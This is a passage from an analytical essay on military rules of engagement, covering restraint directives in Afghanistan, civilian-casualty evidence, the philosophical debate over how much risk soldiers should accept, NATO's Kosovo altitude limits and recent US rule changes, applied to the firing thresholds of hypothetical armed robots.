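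The narrower rule had drawbacks. A journalist described British troops who were pinned down for 45 minutes and could not call in supporting fire. Taliban fighters also learned that some foreign troops would not shoot an unarmed man, so they fired and then dropped their weapons. A German lawyer told Gaston that once soldiers recognised this pattern, they might more readily treat it as hostile intent and shoot. Where that happened, soldiers had begun to show less restraint because their opponents had exploited it.

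The legal definition of self-defence may not fully explain why American troops fired more readily than their allies. Americans often served in more violent areas, and for 12 to 18 months at a time, while many Europeans stayed for four to six. But French soldiers seem to have remained restrained after an ambush killed ten of them in 2008, patrolling less often or insisting on air cover. This suggests that danger alone does not determine how quickly soldiers shoot.

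### Self-defence as a way around other limits

From 2009, tactical directives required the international force in Afghanistan to use less force around civilians, but they could not restrict self-defence. The American definition of self-defence includes responding to hostile intent, so US troops kept much more freedom to fire than their allies. One military lawyer told Gaston that junior soldiers holding a remote base might fire every shot in response to hostile intent. In that case, the directives would have placed almost no limit on their use of force.

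A force with a narrow definition of self-defence can stretch it too. In September 2009, a German colonel, Klein, ordered air strikes on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz. The tankers were stuck in mud, but Klein reported "troops in contact", the label for forces facing an immediate threat. The strikes killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians who had come to collect fuel. A senior commander who served there soon afterwards told Gaston that Klein could not have obtained the strikes any other way under the restrictions then in force. A journalist who had seen some of the investigation material said that the Germans had "manufactured hostile intent". Another commander blamed a siege mentality after heavy German losses, in which case Klein may have believed the threat was real. Either way, the self-defence exception allowed an attack that the other rules would probably have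 stopped.

The same could happen in a machine. Suppose an engineer sets the checkpoint robot's firing threshold at 95 percent, but lowers it to 40 percent when the robot calculates that a car is about to hit it. Nearly every dangerous car at a checkpoint is heading for whatever stands there, so the robot would use the lower threshold almost every time.

### Can a force kill to save an empty machine?

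American rules do not make clear whether soldiers may fire to defend a crewless vehicle. The definitions of hostile act and hostile intent cover "designated" property as well as people, and hostile intent includes a threat of force to impede the mission or the recovery of vital government property. A commander could cite either part to justify defending a crewless vehicle. Devon McGinnis, an Army sergeant who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, told the Harvard clinic that the rule depended on whether you felt that you, your men "or your equipment" were in danger. But the definitions do not explicitly include crewless vehicles, and McGinnis was describing his own understanding of the rule, not an official interpretation.

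If a vehicle does qualify for protection, proportionality may not do much to protect the person attacking it. It limits force to what is needed to stop the attack, but does not require weighing the vehicle's value against the attacker's life. Necessity might be a stronger limit, since nobody aboard an empty vehicle needs saving and the vehicle can sometimes drive away. The Pentagon exempts supervised guns that defend remotely piloted vehicles from special review, but this exemption concerns approval of the weapon and does not settle when it may lawfully fire.

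The European rules would probably be stricter. British soldiers learn to look for an "imminent threat to life", and the French provisions Gaston describes also concern the defence of life. A soldier who killed someone only to save an empty robot would have trouble meeting either standard, though he might be able to justify it if people were relying on the robot for protection.

Lucianna Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, examines in the Naval Law Review (2021) whether the UN Charter allows a state to use force to defend its crewless systems. The Charter rules govern when states may resort to force, not when a soldier at a checkpoint may shoot. States have long treated their military units abroad as extensions of themselves that they may defend, and the US Navy claims the same immunity from foreign seizure and search for its crewless craft as for crewed ones. That immunity makes it unlawful for another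 state to seize such a craft, but does not establish how much force its owner may use to prevent the seizure. Stamper concludes that the Charter framework provides no clear rules and warns that the uncertainty could lead to an unintended conflict.

She describes four incidents in which the United States did not immediately respond with force. In 2012 Iranian jets fired at an American Predator drone and missed. In December 2016 China seized an underwater vehicle in the South China Sea while the American survey ship operating it was nearby. The United States protested, and China handed it back. In June 2019 an Iranian missile missed a Reaper drone by about a kilometre, and later that month Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a $176 million surveillance drone. These cases do not show that the American government thought it had no right to respond, because governments often refrain from using force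 that they consider lawful.

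## What happened when commanders in Afghanistan ordered more restraint?

Between 2008 and 2011, four successive commanders of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan told their troops to use less force around civilians than the law of war allowed. They did this as the fighting was getting heavier, and the coalition then killed far fewer civilians. Soldiers and researchers still disagree about whether more troops died because of the restraint, and the figures are less conclusive than either side suggests.

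### Why protecting troops might endanger them

The generals drew on counterinsurgency theory, which concerns how to defeat rebels who live among the population. The US Army and Marine Corps warned in *Paradoxes of Counterinsurgency Operations*, a passage from their December 2006 field manual, that "Sometimes, the more you protect your force, the less secure you may be". Troops who stay inside a fortified base are hard to shoot, but they lose touch with the people outside, who may know where the bombs are. The insurgents can then choose when and where to attack. The manual therefore advised soldiers to patrol heavily and share the population's risks.

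The "sometimes" is important because the manual cautions against treating the paradoxes as a checklist. It notes that a related warning, against using too much force, does not apply when the enemy is "coming over the barricades". It adds that as violence falls, soldiers may have to use less force and accept more risk to stay involved with the people.

This reasoning raises the firing threshold for soldiers at a checkpoint, because C, the harm from killing a civilian, now includes damage to the campaign. With C at 1, the four soldiers had a threshold of 0.33. If this damage doubles C, their threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5, even though they value their own lives as much as before.

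### Four commanders and their directives

In August 2008, American aircraft bombed the village of Azizabad in western Afghanistan. *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid et al., 2016) reports that a contractor working for US forces had falsely identified a business rival as Taliban. The rival's militia ambushed the patrol that came looking for a Taliban commander, and the patrol called for air support. The UN and Afghanistan's human rights commission put the number of civilians killed at 78 to 92, mostly women and children. US officials insisted for weeks on no more than five civilian casualties, then acknowledged 33 after a video of the bodies emerged.

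General David McKiernan issued a revised tactical directive on 2 September. He said about 90 percent of it re-emphasised existing procedures (Garamone, 2008, *Directive Aimed at Minimizing Civilian Casualties*). It called for Afghan forces to search houses whenever possible and for leaders to be discriminating in their use of firepower. In December McKiernan prohibited air strikes on homes, mosques and other sensitive sites unless they were necessary to protect the force. Because of that exception, the ban did not address much of the problem. Most of the civilian casualties that international forces caused came from unplanned air strikes in support of troops under attack. McKiernan said he relied more on aircraft because he had too few soldiers on the ground. Kolenda and colleagues write that his changes had made no appreciable difference by mid-2009.

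General Stanley McChrystal took command in June 2009, convinced that the coalition would lose the war if it kept killing civilians. His July 2009 directive, which the ICRC reprints in *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions", which remain secret. Foreign troops could not fire into a mosque except in self-defence. McChrystal acknowledged that restraint would put troops at risk, but argued that turning the population against them would create far greater risks.

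A note in the directive still allowed commanders to protect their troops' lives in self-defence, but only where they determined that no other options were available to counter the threat effectively. Soldiers who could safely withdraw arguably had another option, so they might not be allowed to bomb the house from which someone was shooting at them. This was narrower than the standing American rules, which do not require troops to retreat before defending themselves.

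McChrystal's approach became known as "courageous restraint". *What Can An Academic Tell American Soldiers In The Field* (Berman, Felter and colleagues, 2018) defines this as accepting more tactical risk to avoid undermining strategic goals. Nick Carter, the British general in charge of southern Afghanistan, proposed a medal for soldiers who showed it, but the idea never won broad support.

General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010, after senators at his confirmation hearing pressed him on whether the rules endangered troops. He reviewed McChrystal's directive and found it generally sound, but learned that some subordinate commanders had added their own restrictions. Requests for air strikes needed so many approvals that units lost the chance to attack. His August 2010 directive, which Lecolle, Sathyanarayanan and Volle-Marvaldi excerpt, therefore barred subordinates from further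 restricting the use of force without his approval.

Most of the rules in these directives set a minimum standard of restraint, but this one set a maximum. An officer who thought a valley too crowded for artillery could presumably still refuse a particular request, but could no longer impose a standing ban. If an army applied the same rule to robots, a local officer could not raise a robot's firing threshold above headquarters' setting.

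Petraeus also tightened the rules protecting civilians. Before approving a strike, a commander had to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not, he could strike only under two conditions, which are secret but concern the risk to coalition and Afghan forces. Felter and Shapiro (2017) write in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* that McChrystal's directive had accepted that protecting troops might sometimes come second to protecting civilians, whereas Petraeus's made the two equal moral imperatives.

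General John Allen, who commanded the force from 2011, was responding to a different problem. Investigations had shown that soldiers often mistook everyday behaviour for a threat. In November 2011 he ordered troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian, and every compound a civilian structure, "until otherwise apparent". In the text released by ISAF (2011), the NATO-led force, he also told them to investigate every allegation of civilian casualties. Allen wanted to eliminate civilian casualties caused by his own force, but insisted that his order "in no way compromises" the right of self-defence. Some commanders complained that it would restrict them too much. Allen told Kolenda's team that he won them over with data showing that the vast majority of their ordnance was already landing in open areas away from the population.

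### Did fewer civilians die?

In *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (2016), Kolenda writes that the reforms cut the number of civilians killed by the international force by 69 percent by 2012. That figure exaggerates the fall because it compares 828 deaths in 2008, which include people killed by Afghan government forces, with 259 deaths in 2012 caused by foreign troops alone. With Afghan forces included in both years, deaths fell by 62 percent, from 828 to 316, even as the number of American troops rose steeply.

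The figures for air strikes are more informative, because they show how many civilians died relative to the number of strikes. Kolenda and colleagues combined UN counts of deaths with the number of flights on which aircraft used at least one weapon:

| Year | Flights that used weapons | Civilian deaths | Flights per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,050 | 359 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 2,517 | 171 | 14.7 |
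| 2011 | 2,678 | 187 | 14.3 |
| 2012 | 1,975 | 126 | 15.7 |
| 2013 | 1,407 | 118 | 11.9 |
| 2014 | 1,136 | 104 | 10.9 |

Between 2009 and 2010 the number of these flights rose by 23 percent while civilian deaths fell by more than half, so the drop in deaths was not simply a result of less bombing. Most of the improvement in the ratio of deaths to flights came in a single year, and Allen's stricter presumption in late 2011 made little visible difference.

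Felter and Shapiro used coalition records to track the change week by week from January 2009 to January 2010. Coalition troops killed or wounded about four civilians per hundred combat incidents at first, and about two later. Insurgents harmed about 15 civilians per hundred incidents throughout. If the fighting had simply moved away from populated areas, the insurgents' rate would probably have fallen too.

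The decline began in late May, several weeks before McChrystal issued his directive. Felter and Shapiro link it to the command's new emphasis on civilian casualties. Kolenda and colleagues likewise concluded that leadership, training and analysis of past mistakes mattered most, and that written orders were necessary but not enough. McChrystal repeated his message at meetings with soldiers across the country, and staff added civilian harm to the morning briefings. A machine would follow a new threshold without this persuasion, though someone would still have to set it.

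Coalition records have weaknesses. One study found that in 19 of 21 cases, aerial video had missed civilian casualties that investigators later discovered on the ground. But the UN, which made its own count, also recorded a 28 percent fall in civilian deaths caused by the coalition and Afghan government forces between 2008 and 2009.

Changes other than the directives probably explain part of the improvement, though nobody has separated their effect from that of the directives. The number of American troops roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, which should have eased the troop shortage that McKiernan blamed for his reliance on aircraft. The coalition also sent more intelligence analysts and surveillance equipment, which would have helped crews recognise civilians.

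Restraint may also have harmed civilians. Felter and Shapiro point out that limits on firepower protected the Taliban too. They think this probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths in the first year of courageous restraint, since the Taliban caused most of those deaths. Critics also feared that fighters would shelter in villages. Kolenda and colleagues cite military figures that do not show a general shift of that kind. Insurgent attacks within a kilometre of populated areas fell significantly between January 2010 and October 2012. Those figures do not measure how many fighters survived because troops called off a strike.

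### Did civilian deaths lead to more attacks?

McChrystal's claim that restraint would make soldiers safer in the long run can be tested. In April 2010, an advisory team at his headquarters compared civilian casualties with later violence. After the coalition killed civilians, attacks on its forces rose and stayed higher for 14 weeks. Attacks also rose after insurgents killed civilians, but by much less.

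Felter and Shapiro studied the same question with the economist Radha Iyengar and the political scientist Luke Condra. According to RFE/RL, Shapiro told an audience in Washington that avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians meant one fewer attack in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. In Helmand, one of the most violent provinces, avoiding ten average-sized incidents meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty.

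These effects are modest. If troops in Helmand avoid one such incident by holding their fire, but doing so adds more than a one in ten chance of an American casualty, they can expect to suffer more casualties than they prevent. In the checkpoint example, if each incident counts as one civilian death and each casualty as one soldier's death, the later attacks raise C only from 1 to 1.1 and the soldiers' threshold from 0.33 to 0.35. If the Helmand figures are roughly right, McChrystal's case for restraint had to depend mainly on winning the war, because the retaliation his troops would avoid was too small to justify much extra danger.

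It is also unclear why attacks increased. Kolenda and colleagues describe a study of air strikes in Afghanistan that found insurgent attacks rose for at least 90 days after a strike, compared with places the coalition had not bombed. The increase was just as large when the strike killed no civilians. The study suggested that the Taliban were protecting their reputation for resolve rather than avenging the dead. If so, the coalition could reduce retaliation by bombing less often, but not by taking more care to spare civilians.

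There is better evidence that civilian deaths reduced the information the coalition received. In Iraq in 2007 and early 2008, a typical incident in which the coalition harmed civilians led to about 1.6 fewer tips from the public across a province in the following week. Felter and Shapiro also describe a Marine battalion in Helmand in January 2010. A crowd that believed Americans had defaced a Koran threw rocks and bricks at the Marines, some of whom suffered concussions. The rules of engagement allowed the Marines to respond with more force, but none did. In the following months the battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because of tips from local people. The episode shows how restraint could lead to tips, but it does not prove that it did, because Marines this disciplined may already have had good relations with local people.

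### Did the rules cost soldiers' lives?

An Army Ranger officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that came under fire from a two-storey compound. One Ranger was seriously wounded, and the platoon's weapons could not get through the thick walls. The Rangers asked permission for a helicopter to fire a missile, but their superiors refused and told them to return to base. General McChrystal's directive could support either decision, because the Rangers were defending themselves but were also able to leave.

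A British sergeant in Helmand agreed that the coalition had previously killed too many civilians, but complained that "we have got people shooting us and we are not allowed to shoot back". No directive prohibited returning fire, but some junior commanders had evidently made the rules stricter, as Petraeus later found, and some troops held back for fear of the consequences. Another Ranger commander said that fear of getting the unit into trouble with senior leaders was a major reason for compliance.

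The most bitter dispute concerned an ambush near the village of Ganjgal in September 2009. Five Americans, eight Afghan troops and an interpreter died after the patrol's calls for support went unanswered for two hours. Members of the patrol blamed the new rules, but the Army's investigators blamed poor planning, inadequate leadership in the command post and confused reporting. Headquarters had assigned aircraft to another operation, and officers failed to redirect them.

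Hostile fire killed 135 Americans in Afghanistan in 2008 and 465 in 2010, and some critics blamed the directives. But by 2010 there were about three times as many American troops in the country, and roadside bombs and suicide attacks caused about 60 percent of that year's hostile-fire deaths. A rule against bombing houses would not have directly caused those deaths, though it might have helped some of the people who planted bombs escape.

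Kolenda and colleagues looked at deaths in ground engagements, where troops would be most likely to call for air strikes or artillery to defend themselves. They found that the number of deaths per American service member deployed was 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006, the year before the coalition's first directive on air strikes. From this and other evidence, they concluded "with high confidence" that the reforms did not undermine the protection of troops.

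That confidence seems too strong. Only 33 Americans died in ground engagements in 2006, so a 7 percent change for a force of that size amounts to about two deaths. The result also depends on the starting year, because the death rate rose between 2008 and 2011. According to the yearly rates in the team's endnotes, 1.5 of every thousand American troops died in ground combat in 2006, 1.2 in 2008, 1.7 in 2009, when McChrystal issued his directive, and 1.4 in 2011.

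Kolenda reasonably explains that the newly arrived troops were fighting their way into Taliban strongholds in Helmand, Kandahar and Wardak, which would have been dangerous under any rules. The rate then fell by 22 percent between 2010 and 2012, while the protection of civilians was becoming stricter. Critics can interpret the fall differently, because by then Petraeus had reassured soldiers about self-defence and stopped their commanders from adding restrictions. The timing of the peak is also uncertain. The endnotes put it in 2009, but the main text puts it in 2010, apparently because the team counted troops in two ways.

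Other changes affected the rate too. Night raids increased fivefold between February 2009 and December 2010, so troops were fighting in different ways as well as under different rules. Any improvement in medical care would also have reduced deaths without making the fighting less dangerous. Counting the wounded as well as the dead would be a fairer test. Comparing similar firefights in the same districts under different rules would be better still, because a national yearly average cannot separate the effect of the orders from that of other changes.

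Some of the researchers had helped make the policy they were judging. Kolenda drafted McChrystal's counterinsurgency guidance, and Felter led the advisory team that explained it to troops. Even so, their work makes it hard to believe that the directives caused most of the rise in American deaths. If the rules caused the entire increase in the ground-combat death rate between 2008 and 2009, they led to one extra death a year for every 2,000 soldiers deployed. They could still have caused an increase of that size or smaller.

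### Why the restraint lasted, and where it might not

Commanders kept the restraint in place despite rising losses, angry soldiers and two changes of command. Petraeus gave more weight to self-defence, but he kept the limits on air strikes and in some ways tightened them. He and the other generals believed that sparing civilians would help them win.

*From Principle to Practice*, a case study of air strikes in Afghanistan, found that the US military made serious efforts to reduce the risk to civilians only when its doctrine stressed winning the population's support, although it had formally accepted the principles of the law of war throughout. Humanitarian and political organisations had consistently demanded more openness and accountability, with little immediate effect.

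In a war between two regular armies, commanders would have less reason to think that restraint helps them win. McChrystal wrote that counterinsurgency "is different from conventional combat". Felter and Shapiro argue that in a war between states, civilian deaths do little to stop an army from massing its firepower, seizing ground and winning. The legal and moral reasons to spare civilians would remain, but C would include little damage to the campaign, so the soldiers' threshold at the checkpoint would drop from 0.5 back towards 0.33.

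Restraint could also lead to greater losses against an equal opponent. The Taliban could kill soldiers but could rarely destroy a large unit, and the Rangers at the compound could go back to base. An army that gives up a position to an armoured division may not get it back. According to War on the Rocks' *Counter-Terrorism Hangover or Legal Obligation*, some people in the US military already want to abandon practices that reduce civilian casualties as the military prepares for war with a major adversary. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) argues against this, but the research it cites includes a study of how Iraqi civilians shared intelligence, which is evidence about an insurgency rather than a war between major powers.

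Much of the pressure to loosen McChrystal's rules came from soldiers who feared for their lives, and some of their complaints reached Congress. Nobody would make those complaints about the risk to an uncrewed vehicle. But in a war where civilians' goodwill had little military value, the vehicle's commander might see little to gain by having it wait before firing.

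## How much danger should soldiers accept to spare civilians?

If sparing civilians does little to win a war, commanders need another reason to put their troops in danger for it. The law of war requires soldiers to do everything feasible to avoid harming civilians. But as the law professor David Luban points out in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), it never defines "feasible" or directly specifies how much risk a soldier must take. Philosophers have tried to answer that question, most publicly in a dispute over Israel's war in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09.

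### Ranking soldiers above some civilians

In 2005 Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised an Israeli military college, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli major general, published a doctrine for fighting terrorists who live among civilians. It ranks the people an army should try to protect. A state's own civilians rank above its soldiers, and so do foreign civilians in territory under its "effective control". Civilians outside that control, such as a terrorist's neighbours in enemy territory, rank below the soldiers.

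Kasher and Yadlin reason that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and in Israel often a conscript, so the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. They add that a state is not responsible for terrorists mixing with civilians in a place it does not control, so its soldiers should not have to face more danger because of it.

Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, imagine a soldier asking what justifies the danger he is in. They think the state can justify it if he is defending his fellow citizens, but not if he has to separate terrorists from neighbours who stayed despite repeated warnings. They call this extra danger "excessive risk". They deny that their position is a policy of zero risk to soldiers, because ground combat is dangerous anyway. They also accept that attacks must be proportionate and that the army should warn civilians. Israel made more than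 150,000 warning calls during the Gaza war.

Under Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, drivers at a checkpoint come before the soldiers if the army occupies the surrounding town, because the drivers are then under its effective control. In a 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin said that such places call for policing, "which involves no legitimate collateral damage". The soldiers there would have to wait longer than their threshold of 0.33 suggests. Soldiers' lives take priority only where the army has not yet gained control.

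### The case for accepting risk

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars* that soldiers must try not to kill civilians, even at some risk to themselves, and that merely not intending to kill them is not enough. Luban retells Walzer's example of Frank Richards, a First World War soldier whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars in case German soldiers were inside. Richards worried that families might be hiding there, so he shouted a warning first, although any Germans could then have come out shooting. Walzer thinks this was simply what people should expect of a soldier.

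Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit criticized Kasher and Yadlin's ranking using imaginary cases. Suppose Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seizes an Israeli kibbutz, and Israeli soldiers must retake it. The hostages might be Israelis, American Jews who came to support Israel, or Americans who came to protest against it. Or Hezbollah might have filled the empty kibbutz with Lebanese villagers as human shields. Margalit and Walzer argue that the soldiers should take the same risks in every case, because the civilians are equally innocent.

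Kasher and Yadlin replied that the kibbutz is under Israel's effective control, so their doctrine would protect all of these hostages. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army in control of a place would not need to attack it. Luban thinks Margalit and Walzer won this exchange. Kasher and Yadlin later explained that a state can have effective control of a place while still fighting for it, provided it has established authority there and can impose its will. This explanation allows their doctrine to cover the kibbutz, but it makes the protection of identical villagers depend on which side of a border they are on.

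Margalit and Walzer accept that a state owes its own citizens more in other ways, and may, for example, risk soldiers to rescue its own hostages without having to do the same for foreigners. But they argue that soldiers who attack are themselves endangering the civilians nearby, and that nationality does not matter then. They also think phone calls warning people to leave are not enough. Some people stay because they are old or sick, or have nowhere to go, so an army has to find out who is still there, which will probably put soldiers at risk.

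Walzer summarises the duty as accepting "some risk". Kasher and Yadlin object that this is too vague to coordinate a large army, since each commander would interpret it differently. In *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin* (2016), Walzer replies that philosophers in their offices cannot give officers a precise figure. He adds that anyone who accepts proportionality already accepts some extra risk, because if shelling a building would kill too many civilians, the soldiers have to attack it in a more dangerous way. This does not quite follow, since they could also leave the building alone. But Walzer is right that if the mission must go ahead, proportionality can rule out the method that is safest for the soldiers.

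Jeff McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, criticises both sides but gives a strong reply to the argument from the state's duty to its soldiers. Suppose a mother sends her son on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to keep himself safe even if he has to harm bystanders. Her instruction gives him no more right to harm them than an orphan would have. Similarly, McMahan argues, a state's duty to protect its soldiers cannot entitle them to do more harm to foreign civilians. If the harm involved in its defence is too great to impose on its own citizens, it is certainly too great to impose on other people. This argument undermines Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, though it does not show how much risk soldiers must take.

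### If the thing at risk is a machine

Nearly all of this disagreement depends on the soldier being a person. A robot is not a citizen in uniform, and a state owes it no justification for putting it in danger. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking therefore gives an army no reason to put an uncrewed robot's safety ahead of an enemy civilian's. Margalit and Walzer's view would require the robot to take far more risk than a soldier. They say that troops under fire from a rooftop should try to get close enough to find out who is in the building, instead of calling for artillery. A robot could often do that when it would be too dangerous for a person.

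The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) criticizes traditional military ethics for treating saving soldiers' lives as a matter of military necessity, when those lives have value of their own. In the earlier formula, L combined soldiers' military value with the value of their lives in themselves. For a robot, L would include only its usefulness and its price.

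Under the same formula, the philosophers' dispute makes little difference to the robot. Suppose an enemy civilian's death gets half its normal weight in a crude version of Kasher and Yadlin's view and double in a crude version of Walzer's, though neither side proposes such numbers. With q at 0.5, the threshold for four soldiers is 0.20 under Kasher and Yadlin's view and 0.50 under Walzer's. For the robot, the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.99, so people who disagree deeply about how much risk soldiers should accept could still agree that the robot should wait.

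Walzer might disagree with Kasher and Yadlin again if the robot mattered to a mission. Both sides say that efforts to spare civilians should not endanger the mission, so a commander who could not hold a road without the robot might use either view to justify letting it shoot sooner.

Luban also notes that a soldier under fire has a personal reason to prefer his own life, but an officer writing rules at headquarters does not. He therefore thinks it makes more sense to focus on the officer's decision. The person who sets a robot's firing threshold is in a similar position to the officer, with time to think and no personal danger to excuse a low setting.

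### Protection by altitude in Kosovo

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in response to Serbian attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. According to McMahan, the Clinton administration had suffered politically from the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Somalia earlier in the decade, and it gave almost absolute priority to avoiding American casualties. NATO sent no ground troops into combat, and its commanders told pilots to stay above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) to avoid guns and shoulder-fired missiles.

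Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Altitude* (2001), which defends the airmen, quotes a directive from General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander: "The first measure of merit is not to lose aircraft." The directive mentions aircraft, not pilots, so a commander with the same priority might also have tried to protect a crewless plane.

Laser-guided bombs need time to steer, so they often hit fixed targets more accurately from 15,000 feet than from close to the ground. The difficulty at that height was finding and identifying vehicles. One pilot compared the task to bungee jumping off a building and trying to pick out details on the way down.

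On 14 April pilots saw villages burning near Djakovica, in western Kosovo, and then saw what looked like a military convoy leaving the villages. They bombed vehicles on the road until intelligence staff pointed out that the Yugoslav army did not normally travel in such large convoys. About 70 to 75 civilians died. NATO said the vehicles had looked military to the naked eye, although they looked like tractors on the cockpit video.

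Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, later said that under his limits "it was inevitable that we were going to drop a bad bomb". Within hours, he called a wing commander to ask how to change the rules. The new rules allowed observers who guided the strikes to descend to 5,000 feet, and attacking aircraft to 8,000 feet, to check their targets. More than 85 percent of the flights in the zone where NATO hunted for Serbian forces took place under these rules. Pilots still tried to stay above 15,000 feet.

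NATO lost two aircraft and no pilots to the enemy, but the campaign still put pilots in danger. Serbian forces fired almost 700 radar-guided missiles, and one commander thought about 20 of his pilots had come very close to being shot down, most of them while flying well above 15,000 feet.

Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* documented roughly 500 civilian deaths. The Humanitarian Law Center (2026), which has compiled a list of names, counts 450 civilians and 305 members of armed forces killed. The civilians included 217 Albanians, the people NATO said it was protecting. Luban's figure of more than a thousand civilians is well above both counts.

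Nobody has established how many of the civilians killed in NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia would have lived if its planes had flown lower from the start. The Djakovica attack accounts for about one in seven of the deaths. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people, resulted from a targeting error, not from altitude. An intelligence officer had misidentified the building, and no database used to check targets had the embassy's correct location.

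Protecting pilots may also have contributed to deaths in NATO's attack on Serbia's state television station, which killed between 10 and 17 people. NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty International that they had given no specific warning because it would have endangered the pilots, although foreign journalists apparently knew the attack was coming.

The prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked a committee to review NATO's campaign. The committee found that flying above the reach of air defences was not inherently unlawful, provided commanders took practicable steps to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. It thought modern technology had allowed NATO to make that distinction in the vast majority of cases. At Djakovica, an earlier look from a lower altitude would have helped, but the committee did not consider the crews or their commanders reckless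 enough to face criminal charges. It recommended against investigating any incident.

The review did not settle how much danger the pilots should have accepted, which the committee listed among the unresolved questions about proportionality. Its evidence was also limited, since it relied on documents, mostly public ones, and tended to assume that NATO's statements were honest. When the prosecutor's office asked about specific incidents, NATO answered in general terms. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) accused NATO of violating the laws of war. Human Rights Watch argued that the change of rules after Djakovica showed that the earlier precautions had been insufficient.

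### What a ratio of deaths can show

Critics sometimes compare deaths on each side to judge how far an army protects itself at civilians' expense. McMahan does this for the Gaza war of 2008–09. More than a thousand Palestinians died, and most observers agree that the majority were civilians. Ten Israeli soldiers died, four of them from friendly fire. McMahan concludes that Israeli forces probably killed more than a hundred Palestinian civilians for every soldier that Palestinian fighters killed.

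Counting a few more soldiers' deaths changes that ratio a lot. If 600 civilians died, it is 100 to one with six soldiers but 60 to one with all ten. There is no ratio for Kosovo, because no NATO pilot died. A high ratio doesn't prove that soldiers refused to take risks, because it also depends on how well the enemy can fight back, how crowded the area is and whether fighters hide among civilians. Walzer uses casualty figures more cautiously. When Kasher and Yadlin listed dangers that soldiers face and civilians often escape, such as mines and direct enemy fire, he replied that civilians have still suffered far more than soldiers in wars since Korea.

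A force made up only of machines would lose nobody, so dividing civilian deaths by its own deaths would not help distinguish a careful force from a reckless one. Comparing civilian deaths with the number of attacks or the number of machines lost would make more sense.

McMahan thinks Israeli planners probably took Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine into account because of the positions the two men held. But he has no orders showing that soldiers followed it, and the high ratio is not enough to show that they did.

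### The loosening of American rules

In September 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told generals and admirals in Quantico, Virginia, that American forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement" and promised "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters". Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* criticises the speech for ignoring how such rules serve a war's political aims. It accepts that a government may reasonably choose looser rules for a war against a powerful army than for a counterinsurgency, as long as those rules are lawful.

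Hegseth's view comes partly from his service as an infantry officer. He wrote in his 2024 memoir that strict rules on opening fire had put his platoon in greater danger, according to the New York Times reporter Charlie Savage in *Pete Hegseth boasts of 'maximum' engagement from US in Iran*. Savage reports that, as defense secretary, Hegseth dismissed the armed services' top lawyers and closed Pentagon offices that worked to prevent and respond to civilian harm. Human Rights Watch says that he also abolished "civilian environment teams" and that the 2026 National Defense Strategy does not mention protecting civilians.

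Hegseth repeated his complaint about the rules of engagement on 2 March 2026, early in the American war against Iran. In the war's opening hours, an explosion had destroyed an Iranian elementary school next to a naval base that American forces were attacking. Iranian officials said about 175 civilians died, most of them children. A US military investigation preliminarily found that the United States was responsible. The school building had once belonged to the base, but Iran had fenced it off and converted it to civilian use between 2013 and 2016. Officials familiar with the findings told the New York Times that the strike had relied on outdated intelligence, and that it was still unclear why nobody had double-checked it.

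The Pentagon said only that the incident was under investigation. Hegseth said that a general from outside the command running the war would conduct the inquiry and take as long as necessary. He repeatedly said that the United States does not target civilians, and later that no nation takes more precautions to avoid doing so. Savage points out that this does not answer the main question of how carefully the rules required American forces to verify what they were hitting.

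The published evidence does not show that Hegseth's rules or the closure of the offices caused the strike. The rules are secret, and outdated information can cause a disaster even when commanders try to be careful, as it did at the Chinese embassy in 1999. Staff who track civilian sites might have noticed the school, but that is speculation.

The evidence suggests that the strike was an American missile aimed at a fixed building, so a further check would probably have taken time without endangering troops. The strike therefore does not seem to have been a case of soldiers saving themselves. Removing the danger to an army's own people did not ensure that anyone took the time to check again.

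### What makes commanders accept or refuse risk

NATO set the original height limit in Kosovo before the campaign began, so fear of losses explains it better than actual losses do. American air commanders had sent pilots lower in the 1991 Gulf War. On 31 January they ordered A-10 attack aircraft down to between 4,000 and 7,000 feet to find Iraqi tanks. The pilots destroyed more tanks, but their aircraft suffered more damage. When ground troops went into battle in February, Lieutenant General Charles Horner told pilots they had "a sacred duty" to risk their lives to help the troops.

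Commanders accepted danger for the sake of the mission and other soldiers. General John Jumper, who led the US Air Force in Europe during the Kosovo war, said pilots should not have to fly below the clouds unless American troops were in jeopardy. Djakovica is a partial exception. NATO let its pilots fly lower both because civilians had died and because Serbian forces were hard to find, and the two motives are hard to separate.

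The opponent affects how dangerous it is to be careful. Serbian missiles made it dangerous for NATO pilots to fly low, and fighters who hide among civilians make it dangerous to search a building. Kasher and Yadlin argue that accepting the extra risk encourages terrorists to hide among civilians. But opponents do not determine the response, as NATO showed when it lowered its minimum altitude while Serbian forces were still shooting.

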